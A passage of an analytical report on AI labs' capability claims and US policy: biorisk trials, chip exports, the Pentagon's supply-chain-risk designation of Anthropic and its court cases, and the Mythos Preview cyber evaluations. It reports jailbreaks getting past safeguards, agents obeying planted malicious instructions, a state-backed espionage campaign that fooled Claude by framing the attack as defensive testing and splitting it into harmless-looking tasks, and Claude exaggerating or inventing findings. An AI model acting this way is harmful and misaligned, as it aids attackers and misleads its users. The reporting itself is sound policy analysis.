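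Part of the evidence came from trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), biodefence experts gave the plans written with Claude Opus 4 much higher scores and found far fewer critical failures in them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Opus 4 performed significantly better than both Google searches and earlier models. Anthropic presented the trials as an update to an earlier RAND experiment, which had found no significant difference, and attributed the change to better models. Removing the safeguards may also have mattered, since refusals had held back some of RAND's teams.

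OpenAI took a similar step that summer. In June its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that he expected some successors of the company's o3 model to reach its "High" level of biological risk (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced further safeguards for such models. In July the company applied the High level to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI wrote that this was a precaution, as it did not have "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

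Both labs had begun to act when they could not show that a model was safe, instead of waiting for proof that it was dangerous. This is sensible because negative test results are weak evidence of safety, but it changes what the high-risk label means. An official who hears the label might assume that the lab has demonstrated a dangerous ability, when the lab has said only that it can't rule one out. The announcements did not visibly damage the companies' standing with the military, since both won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

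The evidence was also narrower than talk of AI-made bioweapons suggests, because it concerned novices writing plans. An outside specialist who tested Opus 4 for Anthropic judged it unlikely to give experts a seriously worrying amount of help, and found it no more useful to them than an earlier Claude model. Within a year Claude went from scoring below expert virologists to well above them on questions about laboratory problems, but those questions did not test the ability to do laboratory work. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory trial with eight people and fairly basic procedures, and saw no benefit from Claude. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, which suggests that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people had supposed.

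In February 2026 the research group Active Site published the results of a much larger laboratory trial, in which 153 novices had worked for eight weeks the previous summer, some with mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with models and 7% of those without completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference well within chance. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. So the models of 2025 clearly helped novices write better plans, but any help with laboratory work was too small for this trial to establish. Models have improved a great deal since then, and we cannot infer from this result what current ones can do.

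Other researchers argued in 2025 that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), supported this claim with examples of models' answers. Such examples can prove that a model supplies dangerous information, but they don't show how much better a user does with the model than without it, which RAND's 2024 experiment had tried to measure. By August 2026, RAND was proposing nine ways to reduce the risk, in another report described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Amodei's 2023 forecast was therefore right that models would become more useful for developing biological weapons. It is harder to say whether they could supply every missing step by the date he gave, because nobody can safely run the test that would settle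 it.

### The 2024 testing agreements

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in 2025, test their major new models before and after release. The agreements also allowed the institute to work with the labs on ways to measure and reduce risks.

The government gained direct access to unreleased models and a chance to build its own expertise. The institute and its British counterpart published their first joint test that November, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model on biology, hacking and software development, and found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the tested safeguards in most cases. A lab trying to reassure officials probably would not have publicized this result itself.

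The labs gained free expert testing. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT agent. Combined with another technique, they could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic also valued the government's knowledge of what hostile groups are planning, which it could not easily get elsewhere. A lab can estimate how well its model answers questions about pathogens, but it knows little about who is trying to obtain those pathogens.

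The agreements also made a lab's claims more credible. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed worrying improvements in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development, and that exercises with the American and British institutes had backed up its own tests. Yet Anthropic had released the model under its ordinary protections, and later described it as "sufficiently far below" the threshold for stricter ones. The two statements are compatible, because a model can improve and still fall short of a threshold, but officials who read only the first would have been more alarmed than customers who read only the second.

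### Chip exports and Chinese rivals

Until June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's own models, the labs' arguments about export controls concerned chips and foreign competitors. Anthropic made its claim about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its advice on the administration's planned AI strategy. The company predicted that AI systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners could arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. It asked for tighter limits on chip sales, including controls on the H20, which Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier rules. It also wanted the government to be able to test both American and foreign models for national security threats.

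In its submission the same month, OpenAI argued that R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that had drawn wide attention in January, showed America's lead was narrow and shrinking. It called DeepSeek state-controlled, warned that the Chinese government could force the company to manipulate its models, and recommended that allied countries ban Chinese models that threatened users' privacy and security. It also used DeepSeek's strength to argue for relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material, which would have helped OpenAI whether or not DeepSeek was dangerous.

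Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train advanced AI, objected strongly. When Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that smugglers had hidden chips in false pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters, an Nvidia spokesperson accused it of telling "tall tales" and said that American companies should concentrate on innovation. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the export controls a failure, arguing that they had pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei and encouraged China to build its own chip industry. Nvidia had billions of dollars in Chinese sales at stake, while Anthropic stood to benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Trade and production figures can help answer some of the questions they disagreed on, such as how quickly Huawei could replace the restricted chips.

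CAISI, a government body, supplied evidence from outside the industry. In September 2025 it published tests of three DeepSeek models, which lagged behind the best American models, particularly in software engineering and hacking. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would encounter them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. His department administers export controls and promotes American technology abroad, so it had an interest in the result. But anyone could download the DeepSeek models, so other researchers could try to repeat the tests.

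DeepSeek's weak safeguards are a reason for customers to avoid its models, but they have little bearing on whether China should be able to buy chips. The capability gap is more relevant to chip sales. Supporters of export controls could argue that the controls had kept China behind, while Nvidia could argue that American labs were far enough ahead to make sales safe.

Chip policy soon shifted in Nvidia's favour. The government began requiring licences for H20 sales to China in April 2025, as Anthropic had wanted. But in May it withdrew a broader Biden-era rule on chip exports that Anthropic had supported, and in July it said it would let H20 sales resume. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for 25%, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department adopted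 a rule to consider H200 licences case by case. Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The labs' warnings may have influenced the restrictions of early 2025, but they did not keep those restrictions in place.

### Reports of espionage and copying

While the government was loosening the chip rules, Anthropic published two reports about Chinese misuse of Claude. The first, in November 2025, described an espionage campaign the company had detected in September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-backed group. The hackers presented the work to Claude as defensive testing for a security company and split it into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. They targeted about 30 organisations and breached a small number. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a few important decisions in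 each attack.

When a US senator responded to the report by calling for urgent regulation, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture" and that they were using dubious studies to get openly available models regulated out of existence. Security researchers complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as internet addresses and code samples, that would have let other defenders look for the same intruders and check its account.

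The report did include details that a company only advertising its model would have preferred to omit. Claude had often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic also admitted that a simple deception had got past its safeguards. These admissions make it less likely that the story was invented or heavily embellished, but they don't answer LeCun's charge about motive. The missing technical evidence is the stronger objection, because without it outsiders could not confirm how much of the work Claude had done.

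The second report, published in February 2026, concerned distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another. Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and copy its abilities. Anthropic argued that if some of the labs' progress came from copying American models, their success was not evidence that chip export controls had failed, and that they would still need advanced chips to copy on such a scale.

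The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. Copying could explain why Chinese models had improved despite the controls, but it also lets a lab get more out of the chips it already has. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much they improved the labs' models. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for about 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek, the lab that had most alarmed Washington, for only about 150,000, or roughly 1% of the total. Only Anthropic held the full records, so officials who wanted to use the figures to set chip policy would have needed to see the account data or test the Chinese models for signs of Claude's influence.

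## The Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic

While Anthropic was warning Washington about Chinese misuse of Claude, it was arguing with the Department of War over what the American military could do with the model. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed, gives the history. The department granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers whose terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed offensive hacking. But it had never been allowed to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which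 a model could pick out a target and launch a strike by itself.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. From December Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded draft contract language by email.

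On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have broken a rule meant for all suppliers. Both sides also argued their positions publicly. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and discussed the subject with the *New York Times* in February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

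Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, was there, and the government has not disputed her account. By her account, Hegseth said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other vendors, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

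Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. At 3:47 the next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Department of War and some other agencies six months to phase it out. "We don't need it, we don't want it," he wrote. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

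The paperwork came afterwards, starting with a four-page risk memo that Michael wrote on Monday, March 2. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael also emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Within days, the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Claude.

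### Claude's strengths and weaknesses as arguments

Hegseth could ban Anthropic with little harm to the Pentagon if other models could replace Claude, but forcing the company to serve was worth a legal fight only if they couldn't. An administration official told Axios in February that rival companies' models were "just behind", which suggests that losing Claude would put the Pentagon at a disadvantage, but not for long. The two threats still worked together as bargaining moves, because each made it harder for Anthropic to refuse the same clause.

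Claude's lead over the next best model mattered more here than its absolute ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude is worth 10 to the department, the closest rival is worth 8, and the disruption of switching would take away another 1. The department would then lose 3 by giving up Claude. If Hegseth thinks it would lose 4 by making an exception for one supplier, because the others would ask for the same, he will give up the best model available. If the rival were worth only 5, the department would lose 6 by giving up Claude, and he would do better to grant the exception. But he would also have more reason to try to compel Anthropic, so a larger lead would not have been entirely good for the company.

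Anthropic pointed to Claude's limitations. Amodei told Michael that, judging by the company's training and testing, Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. In a January email he wrote that the proposed restrictions came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". His argument about surveillance relied partly on what AI could do. He thought AI had made possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, but he also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

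Anthropic's claim that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons deserves more credit than a boast would, because a company seldom gains by telling a customer about its product's shortcomings. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would be odd if he were exaggerating a weakness to get better terms. But Anthropic also said that removing the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so it might have kept them even if Claude had been reliable.

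The department could check Anthropic's assessment of Claude, because it and outside cloud companies already tested each new model with prompts that imitated real tasks before approving it for use. But Hegseth objected to a supplier making the decision, and didn't argue that Anthropic had misjudged the model. The "all lawful uses" clause would have permitted autonomous warfare without requiring anyone to use Claude for it, so a department that shared Anthropic's doubts could have signed the clause and still kept Claude out of such weapons. Claude's unreliability was therefore a reason for caution, but to justify a contractual limit, Anthropic also had to believe either that it understood Claude's failures better than the military did or that it couldn't leave the choice to the military.

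### Two laws and two courts

The department used two laws with similar wording. Congress included the older one, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the defence authorisation act for 2011. Lawfare traces that law to a breach in which a foreign intelligence service got into classified military networks through malware on a USB drive. The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the 2018 act on supply chain security.

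| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | the same kinds of sabotage, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What it protects | national security systems | agencies' information technology more generally |
| Where a supplier can sue | federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
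| Result for Anthropic | set aside, August 27 | upheld 2–1, September 25 |

Both laws require a written finding that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Section 4713 normally gives the supplier notice and a chance to respond beforehand, but an agency head can postpone both for an urgent national security reason.

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sole authority to hear challenges under Section 4713. That rule does not cover Section 3252, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in the D.C. Circuit and one in the Northern District of California. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it had received notice on March 4 but did not get the March 3 determination until March 19, ten days after it filed.

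The courts disagreed from the start. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation, while leaving the department free to choose other suppliers. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the proceedings, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

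### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin decided the California case on August 27, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She began with the danger Michael had described in his memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

Anthropic presented evidence that once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, the model does not change, and the company cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department tests before accepting. The government offered no contrary evidence and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could attempt that. In her view, Anthropic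 differed from them only in having questioned the department and publicly explained its refusal.

She held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts by an adversary and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The department had also skipped required steps. The law required Hegseth's letters to congressional committees to discuss less intrusive measures, but they did not. Under the department's rules, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic.

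Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause privately. Lin did not believe this, because the department had accepted the two restrictions for about two years and she found no mention of a supply chain risk before the dispute reached the press.

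The timing only partly supports her, since Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's public refusal, and the refusal was also Anthropic's answer on the contract. Michael's memo is better evidence. He wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". But he also cited its contract terms and its questions about a military operation, so both sides can cite the memo.

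Lin then wrote that the government's conduct did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage. By threatening to use the Defense Production Act, Hegseth had implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. Michael had called a deal "very close" the day after the designation. By April, the White House was discussing with Anthropic how the government might use Mythos. Lin added that the government had submitted no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

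The Mythos talks are the weakest of these three points. They took place after the designation and involved different officials, and a government might sensibly use a distrusted supplier's model to look for software flaws while keeping it out of weapons systems. The talks are therefore weaker evidence than Michael's email of what the department believed in early March. Even so, a capability Anthropic announced in April became evidence against the ban imposed in March.

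### The appeals court's ruling

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A recent dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed.

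Lin had examined much of the same evidence and found it weak. The refusals she discussed occurred in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where staff were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. The dispute over the operation amounted to a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier. Before the ban, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

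The judges were partly answering different questions. Lin wanted a reason to think that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model, and the department had none. For the majority in Washington, uncertainty about whether Claude would do what the military wanted was enough. The wording of Section 4713 makes that easier to accept because it covers manipulation by "any person", and a company that trains a model to refuse certain tasks has, in a plain sense, shaped how the model operates. It is much more doubtful that Congress had in mind design choices made openly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

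Anthropic's public account of its safeguards did not help it here. The majority described how the company trains Claude to follow a written constitution, and quoted Amodei's explanation that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". To a military customer that wants the final say, such statements describe a product with views of its own, though Anthropic may have hoped they would reassure people. Safeguards that reassure an agency worried about misuse by others can seem like a defect to an agency that might itself be refused.

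Claude's unpredictability also came up at the hearing in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and that Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, so it could hardly deny that the model was imperfect. But every large AI model is unpredictable to some degree, including those of the suppliers Hegseth preferred, so unpredictability can't explain why the department excluded only Anthropic.

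The majority rejected the constitutional claims that Lin had accepted. It held that the department had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. On the speech claim, it found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach". According to Law&Crime, she turned to the text of Section 4713 and said that "for the life of me" she did not see the evidence for it. President George H.W. Bush appointed Henderson, and Trump appointed the two judges in the majority.

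The government's best argument, which does not depend on sabotage, is that a supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it provides an essential AI system and keeps control over some lawful uses of it. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute after Lin's decision, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The argument is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker justification for a security designation, because the department could have ended the contract in the ordinary way and Amodei had offered to help. The government told Lin that ordinary procurement powers would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but she noted that Michael had not mentioned this in his memo and that existing rules already restrict some subcontractors.

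On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. Its main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), was that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also criticises the ruling for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of their position.

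On November 20, while the petition was still undecided, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Those cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but they are little evidence of how often it lets them stand.

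### What Claude's value bought Anthropic

Until the autumn of 2025, Anthropic did business with the military while keeping its two restrictions. Its government customers praised Claude, and the Pentagon had raised no supply chain concern. We can't tell how much Claude's quality contributed to the Pentagon's tolerance of the restrictions, because nobody had yet pressed Anthropic to choose between them and the contract.

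Claude's quality did not win Anthropic an exception when Hegseth pressed, or limit the punishment to a lost contract. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they took full effect, would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The company had an incentive to give the court large estimates, and Lin's injunction kept them from being tested. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year moved its Food and Drug Administration work to a competing model. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the injunction was already protecting the company.

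Trump and Hegseth wanted the military to keep using Claude for up to six months, which Anthropic told the appeals court was hard to reconcile with banning other contractors from using it. The delay in replacing Claude probably reflects how much the military had come to depend on it more than how good the model was, since replacing even a mediocre system takes time. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so the department had another supplier without waiting for a rival to catch up.

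Claude's value helped Anthropic more in court, at least in California, where Lin counted Hegseth's threat of compulsion against the government. It mattered little in Washington, where the majority focused on who controlled Claude's behaviour. The rulings let the department exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin rejected the wider bans. Some contractors may go further than they have to. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised them to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

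Mythos strengthened Anthropic's claim to have something the government could not easily buy elsewhere, but the department did not withdraw either designation. The government's lawyers kept defending both in court.

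## Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April and May 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, while it was fighting the Pentagon's designations in court. Early rulings kept the company out of Pentagon contracts but let it do business with the rest of the government. Within two weeks of the announcement, some civilian agencies were asking for the model, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using it.

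### What Anthropic claimed

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. They found that when a user asked it to, the model could find and exploit zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search that found it took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

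Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the damage on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, full control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets.

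Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, makes the Firefox result look less dramatic. The test had 250 trials and left out the browser's sandbox, which normally limits the damage an exploit can do. Almost every success used the same two flaws, so the 181 exploits show how reliably the model could use a few weaknesses rather than how many it had found. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat its predecessors. In all, it exploited four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The model also failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial systems in outside testing, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

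According to the system card, Anthropic withheld the model largely because the abilities that help defenders find flaws would also help attackers. Anthropic adds in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, did not require this. Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and judged the risk of catastrophe low. Hacking was not among the risks assessed, so this finding does not conflict with the decision to withhold the model, but that decision was a judgement and the company could have decided otherwise. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into a complete attack.

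Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview to the public, but gave chosen defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and says that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also had access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

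### Which claims outsiders could check

| Claim on April 7 | Evidence | Who could check it at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Decades-old flaws in OpenBSD and the video library FFmpeg | Published descriptions and patches | Anyone able to read the code |
| 181 working Firefox exploits | Anthropic's own test, using flaws already fixed | Testers with access to the model |
| 83% on CyberGym, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6 | A public benchmark of 1,507 known flaws | Testers with access to the model |
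| Thousands of serious flaws in other software | Contractors' review of 198 reports | Anthropic, its contractors and the developers it had told |

The last claim did the most to make the model seem dangerous, and it was the hardest for outsiders to test. Carlini and colleagues said that developers had not yet patched more than 99% of the flaws, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. They acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To partly address the problem, they published hashes for a number of flaws and exploits. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Changing the document changes the string, so once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can confirm that the company had it in April. This prevents Anthropic from inventing a discovery afterwards, but readers in April could not use the hash to judge whether the flaw was serious.

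In 89% of the 198 reports, the contractors gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. Carlini and colleagues calculated that, if this held for the rest, Anthropic had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. The model's ratings were less accurate in a larger sample. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), published on May 22, reports on 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers found that 91% were real but only 62% were high or critical. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of all 6,202 flaws that the model had rated high or critical would actually be so.

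Open-source software maintainers were stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the severity ratings of flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. If the reviewed sample is representative, Anthropic was right in April to speak of thousands of serious flaws. However, its model overstated the severity of many of them, and there was little sign of this in the first 198 reports.

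### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had no product to sell, had access to the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

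Such exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack machinery. By May 22, according to Anthropic's update, AISI had seen the model finish both simulations.

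AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, while the model was still making progress, so an attacker with more money might do better. But the simulation was in some ways easier than a real attack, since the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended organisations, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against good defences.

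The improvement from 16 steps to 22 is compatible with the much larger-sounding one from 2 exploits to 181, because an exploit works only if every part of it works. Suppose an attack has ten parts and a model's chance of getting each one right rises from 60% to 95%. Its chance of completing the attack then rises from 0.6% to about 60%, a hundredfold increase. Progress therefore looks more sudden when measured by finished attacks than by completed steps. Carlini and colleagues called the model a "watershed moment for security". AISI called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly, a more sober description of the same results.

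### Smaller models and the same flaws

AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding software flaws, disputed how much of this required Mythos Preview. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, gave eight small or cheap models code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. All eight found a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. One of these models uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model worked it out completely, another worked it out partly, and one classified the code as secure.

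Fort gave the models a great deal of help. He had already picked out the faulty function and, for the FreeBSD flaw, told them what it did and which of its data came from the network. When he asked how an attacker might exploit the flaw, he also told them which protections were missing. Mythos Preview had received only a general request to find a vulnerability and had searched the program on its own. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the same objection. Fort acknowledged the difference and said his experiments did not show small models finding and exploiting the flaw by themselves.

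A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability after the FreeBSD code had been fixed. Fort tested six models three times each on both versions. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but only one recognised the new code as safe in all three runs, and three wrongly flagged it every time. If a model searched a program with 1,000 functions, one of them faulty, and flagged the faulty one along with a fifth of the others, its users would have about 200 false alarms to check for one real flaw. Fixed code that closely resembles a known flaw is probably harder to judge than ordinary code, so the rate of false alarms in a real search may be lower. Fort took the result as support for his view that the system for checking a model's findings matters more than the model.

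The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* also covers tests by the security company Vidoc, which used larger models that were already on sale and gave them tools for examining code. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models found a flaw in the cryptography library Botan every time, but both misunderstood the one in wolfSSL, a similar library. These results are better evidence than AISLE's that defenders could find serious flaws without waiting for Mythos Preview. In its May update, Anthropic agreed that many public models could find large numbers of such flaws, but said they missed the most sophisticated ones and were worse at exploitation. Neither AISLE nor Vidoc had tested exploitation with working attacks.

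Rivals soon caught up on exploitation too. According to the website Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with Mythos Preview's 3, a difference that could easily be chance with so few attempts. AISI grouped the two models together as recent jumps in ability. It estimated that models anyone can download were about five months behind the leaders on some tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025, but warned that the estimate might not hold for abilities at the level of Mythos Preview. On June 30, *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (Axios, 2026) reported that a range of security tools already rivalled Mythos at finding and exploiting critical flaws. Anthropic had predicted in April that such capabilities would soon spread, so their arrival elsewhere doesn't show that it had exaggerated, but the company's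 lead, and any bargaining power that depended on it, lasted a few months at most.

### Flaws reported and flaws fixed

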